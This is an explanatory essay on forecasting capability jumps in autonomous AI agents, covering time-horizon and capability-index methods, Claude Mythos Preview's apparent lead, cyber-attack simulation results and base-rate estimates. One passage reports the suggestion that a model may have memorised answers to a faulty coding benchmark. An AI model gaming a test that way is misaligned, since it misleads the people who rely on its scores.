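# Forecasting sudden jumps towards autonomous AI agents

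## Autonomous agents, capability scores and what counts as a jump

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Such systems write and test software, search for information and run experiments, and each generation takes on longer tasks than the last. Forecasters try to estimate how fast this progress will continue and how likely it is to come in jumps. A jump is a rise in measured ability well above the prior trend.

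In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours in pre-release testing to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. If Anthropic's next model could handle unsupervised tasks ten times as long, could anyone have predicted that from the results of earlier models, and who outside the company would know? METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. But Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because it might help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the report's conclusions.

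### Autonomy as a matter of degree

To test a model for autonomy, testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the loop of actions and results. The model and scaffold together make up the agent.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on how long a task it can finish and how reliably, and the more reliable it has to be, the shorter the tasks it can handle. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes, but for 80% success the limit fell to 15 minutes. A 50% success rate may be acceptable to someone who checks every result and can try again, but someone who leaves an agent alone with a company's live systems needs 80% or much higher.

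How much help agents need is harder to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and struggled in particular when they got no clear feedback or had to find information for themselves. Much office work is like that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, although two had the highest general capability scores on record. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmark scores and real work is enormous: at 80% success, the task lengths that benchmark scores imply are 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of tasks, so they are a poor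 guide to the exact size of the gap, but they are a good reason to keep supervising agents that score highly.

### The time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on them. The shortest took seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. They ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

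P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two figures, 59 minutes and 15 minutes, give a β very close to 1, so its odds of completing a task are roughly h divided by t. Those odds are about one to two on a two-hour task, or a 33% chance, and the chance on a four-hour task is about 20%. Doubling the horizon would raise the chance to 50% on the two-hour task and 33% on the four-hour task.

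Time horizons are commonly misread in three ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, the human times are for people new to the project, who may take much longer than those who know it. When METR tried its method on fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

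A small improvement in a model can also look like a leap in its time horizon, because task difficulty does not rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly grows between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent models are well past that range, but in May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

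### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks last a year or two before they reach saturation, the state in which the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting many benchmarks, 41 at present by Epoch AI's count, on a single scale of model ability. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI:

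expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. Ability and difficulty affect the predicted score only through the difference between them, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same S-curve as before, but METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI estimates both difficulty and ability from the models' scores.

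Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's documentation, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same ten-point increase should raise the score only from 39% to 59%. A large jump on one benchmark can therefore reflect an unremarkable increase in ECI.

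Epoch AI set the index's scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to those two. The index tracks the time horizon fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon fits with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a single score can hide differences between kinds of tasks. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A jump confined to long agentic work could show up only faintly in the index, because the index also covers many other kinds of tasks.

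Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, here called AECI. The reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with too few links to the public data for the two sets of scores to be comparable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the public index, while AECI showed it above trend.

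### The size of a jump

Points on an index mean little to most people, and a doubling of the time horizon means something different when doublings are frequent. Dividing by the slope of the trend turns either into time:

jump size = (model's score − trend value at its release date) / slope of the trend

The result is the size of the jump in months of earlier progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, should not count as a jump. It scored 161.7, which is 1.6 points above the trend line's 160.1, or about six weeks of progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so the model could have been anywhere from a month behind the trend to four months ahead.

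The number of months of progress a jump represents depends on the trend used. A model seven points above the line is six months ahead at 14 points a year, but fourteen months ahead at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the older kind of model. The line should also be fitted only to models released before the one in question, since including an exceptional model pulls the line upwards and makes its jump look smaller.

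The trend in time horizons is straight on a logarithmic scale, so the size of a jump is the number of doublings above trend multiplied by the doubling time. A horizon four times the expected one is two doublings above trend, which is 14 months if the doubling time is seven months and 8 months if it is four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation. If the error affects all models alike, it doesn't change the size of a jump, because the whole trend line moves with the horizons. An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way, and it would distort the results most at the frontier, where people look for jumps.

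### Jumps, faster trends, thresholds and surprises

People use "jump" for at least four different events, and they call for different forecasts.

In a one-off jump, the line shifts upwards and then continues at its old rate. An unusually large training run might cause this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers that explanation for Mythos Preview: if Anthropic used more computing power for it than the trend would suggest, later models may fall back to a slower pace.

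A faster trend is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, so the distance from the old trend keeps growing. If the rate doubles, models are one year ahead of the old trend after a year, and two years ahead after two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic put recent progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. After one year, the ends of that interval correspond to leads of about four months and two years. Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for a faster trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause.

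A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress look the same when the first model appears above the trend line, and sometimes both happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* includes a fit that allows both a shift in level and a change in slope at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's later trend lines, reasoning models started in September 2024 almost five points above the older kind, about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then improved more than twice as fast. Telling a jump from an acceleration requires further releases. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the rate took two to three months to detect with a realistic amount of noise. The same procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so a detection is little more than a reason to look closer.

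An agent can cross a practical threshold without any break in the data. A firm might delegate eight-hour tasks only when an agent completes 80% of them. With β at 1, this requires a horizon of 32 hours. At a horizon of 16 hours, the agent succeeds two times in three, so the firm delegates none of these tasks. After one more ordinary doubling, it delegates them all. Its staff would remember a sudden change, even though every model was on the trend line.

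Whether progress is surprising depends on what the forecaster expected. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days over 2019–2025, but every 143 days when they used only models from 2024. Anyone who extrapolated the longer record would have expected horizons to grow 3.4-fold in a year. Steady growth at the recent rate gives 5.9-fold, so the forecast would have been far too low even without a jump. Experts also underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra abandoned her January 2026 forecasts within weeks because she had concluded that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Conversely, a real jump will not surprise forecasters who predicted it.

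### Medians and tails

A forecast should be a probability distribution, either over how capable the best model will be on a given date or over when a model will first reach a given level of capability. The median splits the distribution in half, and the tails are the unlikely outcomes at either end.

Epoch AI's trend, which uses data from 1 September 2026, gives an ECI of about 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. At the trend's slope, the top of that interval is five or six months ahead of trend and the bottom is about three months behind. The method gives a 5% chance of a model scoring above the interval. But it accounts only for uncertainty about the trend line's position and the usual scatter of models around it. It doesn't account for a break in the trend, which is the main risk for anyone worried about jumps.

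The median can mislead here because two forecasters could publish nearly the same median and still disagree about whether to prepare now. Suppose a smooth trend would bring some dangerous level of autonomy between 30 and 42 months from now, with every date in between equally likely. The median is 36 months. If there is also a 15% chance that a jump brings it within the first year, the median only moves to 35 months, but the chance of having less than a year to prepare rises from zero to 15%.

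*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to prepare for AI developments that forecasts suggest are unlikely if being unprepared would be very damaging. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan for the same reason, even if they think one unlikely. The report also recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities rather than only extrapolate trends.

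## Past jumps, their size and the base rate they give

Anyone preparing for a jump has to estimate how likely one is. They can weigh the general arguments for and against expecting technology to advance in small steps, and they can count past jumps in AI and elsewhere.

### The argument for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that powerful AI will follow AI that is slightly less powerful. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful, so if many people are trying to build something, one of them will build the worse version first and put it to work. By this reasoning, an agent that can run a software project alone for a month should come after agents that can do so for three weeks, and those earlier agents will already have changed how firms work.

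Christiano still expected the transition to be fast. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Christiano in a written debate in 2021, having made much of his case earlier. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, but he doubts that they will be almost as useful. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor as an example. If each neutron produces k more on average and k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1−k), which is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached 1.0006 in December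 1942, and its activity doubled about every two minutes. Each layer of graphite and uranium had improved the pile slightly, but no earlier version could sustain a reaction. But Fermi measured the neutron count as the pile grew and predicted almost to the layer when the reaction would sustain itself, so a threshold need not surprise someone who is measuring the right quantity.

The two also disagree about what human evolution implies. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have science and industry. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that small changes to a mind can greatly change what it can do. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so there was no pressure to improve those abilities until late. He argues that AI developers select every model for usefulness, which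 should bring out useful abilities as soon as they are achievable.

Christiano's argument also depends on many people working on the problem. Yudkowsky thinks research fields can overlook a workable idea for years, so the first group to find it may immediately overtake everyone else. Christiano thinks this happens mostly in small fields, and that progress becomes smoother as money and researchers arrive. AI now has plenty of both, which supports Christiano's view. But even with this competition, a company could still find something its rivals have missed and keep it secret.

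In 2022, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had considered this about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone undecided between their views should have moved to odds of two to one in favor of Yudkowsky's. This is modest evidence, and it bears on how fast AI was improving as much as on whether it improves in jumps.

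For autonomous agents, the disagreement is mainly about how many separate abilities long tasks require. Agents' usefulness should rise fairly smoothly if they need dozens of skills that improve at different times, but it could rise steeply if most of those skills are of little use until agents gain one more, such as noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

### Jumps in the history of technology

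AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold, spent several years looking for jumps in the history of technology. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020). The group collected records of the best performance over time for 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of Atlantic crossings. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend to calculate how many years it would have taken to reach the same level. They counted anything over ten years as a jump and anything over a hundred as a large one.

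Ten events produced large jumps that held up when the group examined the data closely. These were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of 1918 (whose shells flew higher than any earlier man-made object), the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

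Many of the jumps on the list had one of two causes. The telegraph, the bomb and the superconductor each used a physical effect or material that earlier record holders had not. The *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge used largely familiar engineering, but their builders chose to make them far larger than their predecessors. The bridge's main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. In AI, the equivalents are new training methods and unusually large training runs.

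The list weakens Christiano's argument less than it might seem to. Engineers had laid a telegraph cable under the English Channel by 1851, so a worse version of the Atlantic cable did come first, although it didn't shorten the time a message took to reach America, which still depended on ships. The 1858 Atlantic cable was also poor and failed within weeks. Whether a technology jumps depends a good deal on the measure chosen. The atomic bomb was a jump of several thousand years' progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

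About 32% of the trends contained at least one large jump. The rate of large jumps was 1.4% per new data point and about 0.1% per year of a trend. Grace warned that these rates are probably too high for an arbitrary trend, since the group picked many of its trends because someone thought they contained a jump.

The rates are also hard to apply to AI, because the study measured jumps in years of progress and AI changes substantially within months. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days over the long run. At that pace, ten years of progress multiplies the horizon by about 200,000, so a model could go from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks overnight without meeting the study's definition of a jump. Estimating how often jumps worth a few months of progress occur requires cases from AI itself.

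### The first reasoning models

The clearest case on the public index is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, when the frontier shifted upwards and its rate of progress rose from 6 to 14 ECI points a year. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored four points above the trend line for non-reasoning models when it came out, equal to about eight months of progress. Three months later, o1 scored more than eight points above the line, or about sixteen months of progress. Developers kept releasing non-reasoning models, which stayed fairly close to their own trend line. The last one Epoch AI counts, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, two months after o1, and scored five points lower.

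The faster trend mattered more than the jump. A forecaster who extended the old line to June 2026 would have expected a top score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper trend that followed accounts for the rest. A forecaster who noticed the jump in September 2024 but assumed that the old rate would then resume would therefore still have predicted far too low a score.

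After the break, progress was steady. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than six weeks ahead of the trend line fitted to them. Some of that closeness is expected because the line was fitted to these same models, but such a small scatter among thirteen models from three companies is what Christiano's argument predicts for a crowded field.

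### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced AECI, and on that index Mythos Preview appeared well above the company's earlier trend. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, gives the figures. Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 follow a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

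5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5 months

Anthropic also compared the slope of the trend before and after a chosen breakpoint, which gave more dramatic results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The later segment then covers only the two months to Mythos Preview, so its slope depends almost entirely on one model's score and release date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have roughly halved. The model's lead over the old trend line would also have shrunk, but only from 5.8 points to about 3.5. Statistical tests for a break have little data to use when only one model comes after it.

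It is debatable which date to use for Mythos Preview. The lead is about six and a half months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version, six weeks before the announcement. But analysts date most models by their public release, and Mythos Preview had not had one. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public data from about a month after the announcement, points out that a model can look ahead of the trend because its developer revealed it early. OpenAI had revealed o3's strong results months before customers could use the model.

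The score is also uncertain. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place a model this strong, and found that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model's strengths look larger or smaller. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it is released, the company refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. It still described the error bars as quite large.

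Much of the lead disappears when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a public ECI score of 160.4 from the benchmarks that Anthropic and Epoch AI have in common. That would put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A version of the estimate with some better benchmarks puts it two months ahead. The lead is smaller partly because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch AI's figures, Opus 4.6 was about two months behind the industry's trend in February, so part of the apparent jump on Anthropic's own chart was the company catching up with OpenAI.

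A faulty benchmark can exaggerate a jump. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend, its largest lead on any test in the analysis. It scored 93.9%, but OpenAI had found in February that at least 82 of the problems were faulty, which would limit a legitimate score to about 84%. *How good is Mythos?* suggests the model may have memorised some answers, while Anthropic maintains that memorisation is not the main reason for the gains. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, the model's lead was about three months.

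Even a jump of a few months' progress could greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's rise on the index since Opus 4.6 into nearly three doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. The conversion used the steepest of Anthropic's slopes and assumed that the index and the horizon would continue to rise together. METR's tasks could not be used to check the result because they were not reliable above 16 hours.

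### What came after Mythos Preview

A one-off jump and a faster trend would lead to different scores for the next models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old trend line, well within the error. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had been ahead because it was a larger model. The score is weak evidence of whether progress had sped up, because Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview.

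In its July report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic scored that model at 162.1 points and June's Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. Opus 4.8 had been on the old trend line, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Claude Mythos 5.1 later scored 162.0, which Anthropic described as above the old line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview.

These scores hardly rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Mythos Preview's score at about 161, read off Anthropic's chart. If the rate had become 28.8 points a year, the frontier would have been near 170 by the time Opus 5 arrived, above that model's 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3. If the old rate had resumed after a one-off jump, the frontier would have been near 165. The actual score was lower than either, and on these numbers Anthropic's lead over its old trend line had halved to about two and a half months. That estimate of the lead is rough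 because Anthropic recomputes the whole index for each report, which shifts the scores a little.

Among the models Anthropic released up to that summer, Mythos Preview looks more like a one-off jump than the start of a faster trend. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but that finding drew on internal data, which could include models that outsiders never see. Anthropic attributes the jump to human research rather than help from AI, but won't describe that research.

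### Why estimates of the cyber jump differ

Anthropic claimed that the biggest leap was in cybersecurity, but two careful estimates of its size differ widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the index. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public results and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months, and GPT-5.5 about 1.4 months ahead.

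Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and several of its results came out only later. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model was known to have completed the harder of two network simulations run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The April version then completed it in three of ten attempts.

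Saturation also hid the difference. The strongest evidence in *How good is Mythos?* against a big jump comes from CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was essentially saturated by then, and Anthropic dropped it in July for that reason. Newer tests left more room for scores to differ. On one of them, ExploitBench, Anthropic counted 132 complete successes for Mythos 5 and 2 for Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier.

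The two analyses also pool their benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* takes the median lead across tests, which can hide a large gain on a few of them. A model that is level with the trend on four tests and ten months ahead on a fifth has a median lead of zero, even if the four are saturated and the fifth is therefore more informative.

Seven months is therefore the better estimate for the model that Anthropic's partners received, but it mostly describes skill at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that in May, just after the partners got access, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws in their software at 3.6 times the 2025 rate. But they had also started spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already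 checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### A network test that went from never to always

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported a much more abrupt result. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and the institute then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the hardest of these as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, including all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

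The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the test's designers had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Few outsiders were better placed to judge than the designers, who had watched a model beat their previous test only months before.

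It is unclear how many months of progress this jump represents, because pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden change. In the institute's April test, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. But *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. A slightly worse version had therefore come first, as Christiano would expect, though this was not visible in the list of models that passed. For someone defending a network, however, the difference between 28 and 32 steps may be what matters most.

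### From counts to probabilities

A base rate turns past cases like these into a probability. Suppose that k out of n comparable cases were jumps. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case is a jump at:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible rate as equally likely before seeing any data. It never gives a probability of zero, which is useful for events that are rare or have not happened yet.

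On Epoch AI's index, 17 models set a new overall record after GPT-4 and up to June 2026. One of them, the first reasoning model, was at least five months ahead of its trend. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 2/19, or 11%, chance that the next record-setting model will make a jump of that size. The chance of at least one such jump within a year is higher, because reasoning models set records about seven times a year. Each record without a jump lowers the estimated chance that the next will be one, so the chance of seven in a row without a jump is 17/19 × 18/20 × … × 23/25, or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of at least one.

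The weakness of Laplace's rule is its starting point. With no data at all, it gives the first case a 50% chance of being a jump, and 17 releases are too few to outweigh that. Tom Davidson tackled this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, taken from comparable cases:

(k + 1) / (1/p + n)

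With p at one half, this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, and counted each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success between 2021 and 2036. Davidson instead set p at 1/300, based on how often ambitious research goals have succeeded, which gave 4%. Counting trials by growth in computing power or research effort instead of years raised the chance, and his overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so the 8% was only a starting point, and progress since then has made it out of date.

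AI Impacts' figure of 1.4% of data points, or about 1/70, can serve as p for jumps. This gives a probability of 2/87, or about 2%, that the next record-setting model is a jump, and 15% that at least one of seven such models is. The table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of cases.

| Comparable cases | Cases | Jumps | Next one is a jump | At least one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
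| Record-setting models after GPT-4, Laplace's rule | 17 | 1 | 11% | 49% |
| Only those after the first reasoning model, Laplace's rule | 12 | 0 | 7% | 35% |
| Anthropic's own records up to Mythos Preview, on AECI, Laplace's rule | 8 | 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Record-setting models after GPT-4, Davidson's formula with p = 1/70 | 17 | 1 | 2% | 15% |
| AI Impacts' large jumps, raw frequency | – | – | 1.4% | 9% |

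The Anthropic row is too high because the count ends with the model that prompted people to start counting. The two rows that use AI Impacts' rate are probably too low, since that rate covers only jumps of more than a century of progress. A probability between 15% and 50% is reasonable for a five-month jump on a general index within a year. There are so few cases that one more such jump, by the next record-setting model, would raise the first row from 49% to 63%.

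The same counts provide very little evidence about the chance of a much larger jump, worth several years of progress. None of the 17 models made one, so Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance that the next release will. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the rule's starting assumption and the shortage of data. Davidson's formula, with p set to 1/70, gives about 1%.

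## How steady improvement can look sudden

Counting past jumps gives a probability of another one but doesn't explain what causes them. One common cause is steady improvement on tasks that need many steps in a row to go right. An agent can fail such a task almost every time for years and then start to pass within a few releases.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right with the same probability p. Its chance of finishing is p^100, which is 0.6% if p is 95%, 37% if p is 99%, and 90% if p is 99.9%. Testing single steps would show only a small improvement from 95% to 99.9%, even though the agent has gone from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it.

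Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
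| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles H. Time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially even while single-step accuracy seems to have levelled off just below 100%.

An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong and halves that error rate every four months would complete 0.6% of 100-step tasks at the start, 8% after four months, 28% after eight and 53% after a year. A year before the start, with an error rate of 40%, it would have completed practically none. Its success rate would take about 18 months to climb from 10% to 90%. For 1,000-step tasks, the climb would take just as long but start 13 months later. METR's S-curve is flatter, and with β at 1 the same climb takes about 25 months.

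Compounding alone therefore produces rapid improvement, but not a sudden jump. The improvement can still look sudden if a developer goes many months between releases, or if a scoreboard lists only the models that passed.

### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used minutes of human working time instead. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way:

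P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, the formula gives 24% on a two-hour task and 6% on a four-hour task. METR's curve gives 33% and 20% for the same tasks. Ord found that the two curves fit the data about equally well overall.

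Under the half-life model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. Agents would therefore reach 99% success on tasks of a given length just over six doublings after reaching 50%, or about two years later if horizons double every four months.

The simple version of this reasoning assumes that every mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, and the success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to check its own work would help this agent as much as a tenfold cut in its error rate. If the agent repairs the same share of mistakes throughout the task, its hazard rate stays constant and its half-life is longer. The constant-hazard model no longer fits if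 mistakes become easier or harder to repair as the task goes on.

People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because they were good at fixing earlier mistakes. But their ability also varied, and the most able people would account for more of the successes on long tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

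Some language models have the opposite problem, in which one mistake leads to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then asked them to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors when their own history contained more of them, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

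In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He now preferred a Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall time scale. With k at 1 this is the half-life model again, and with k below 1 the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters a great deal for high reliability. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't settle which is right.

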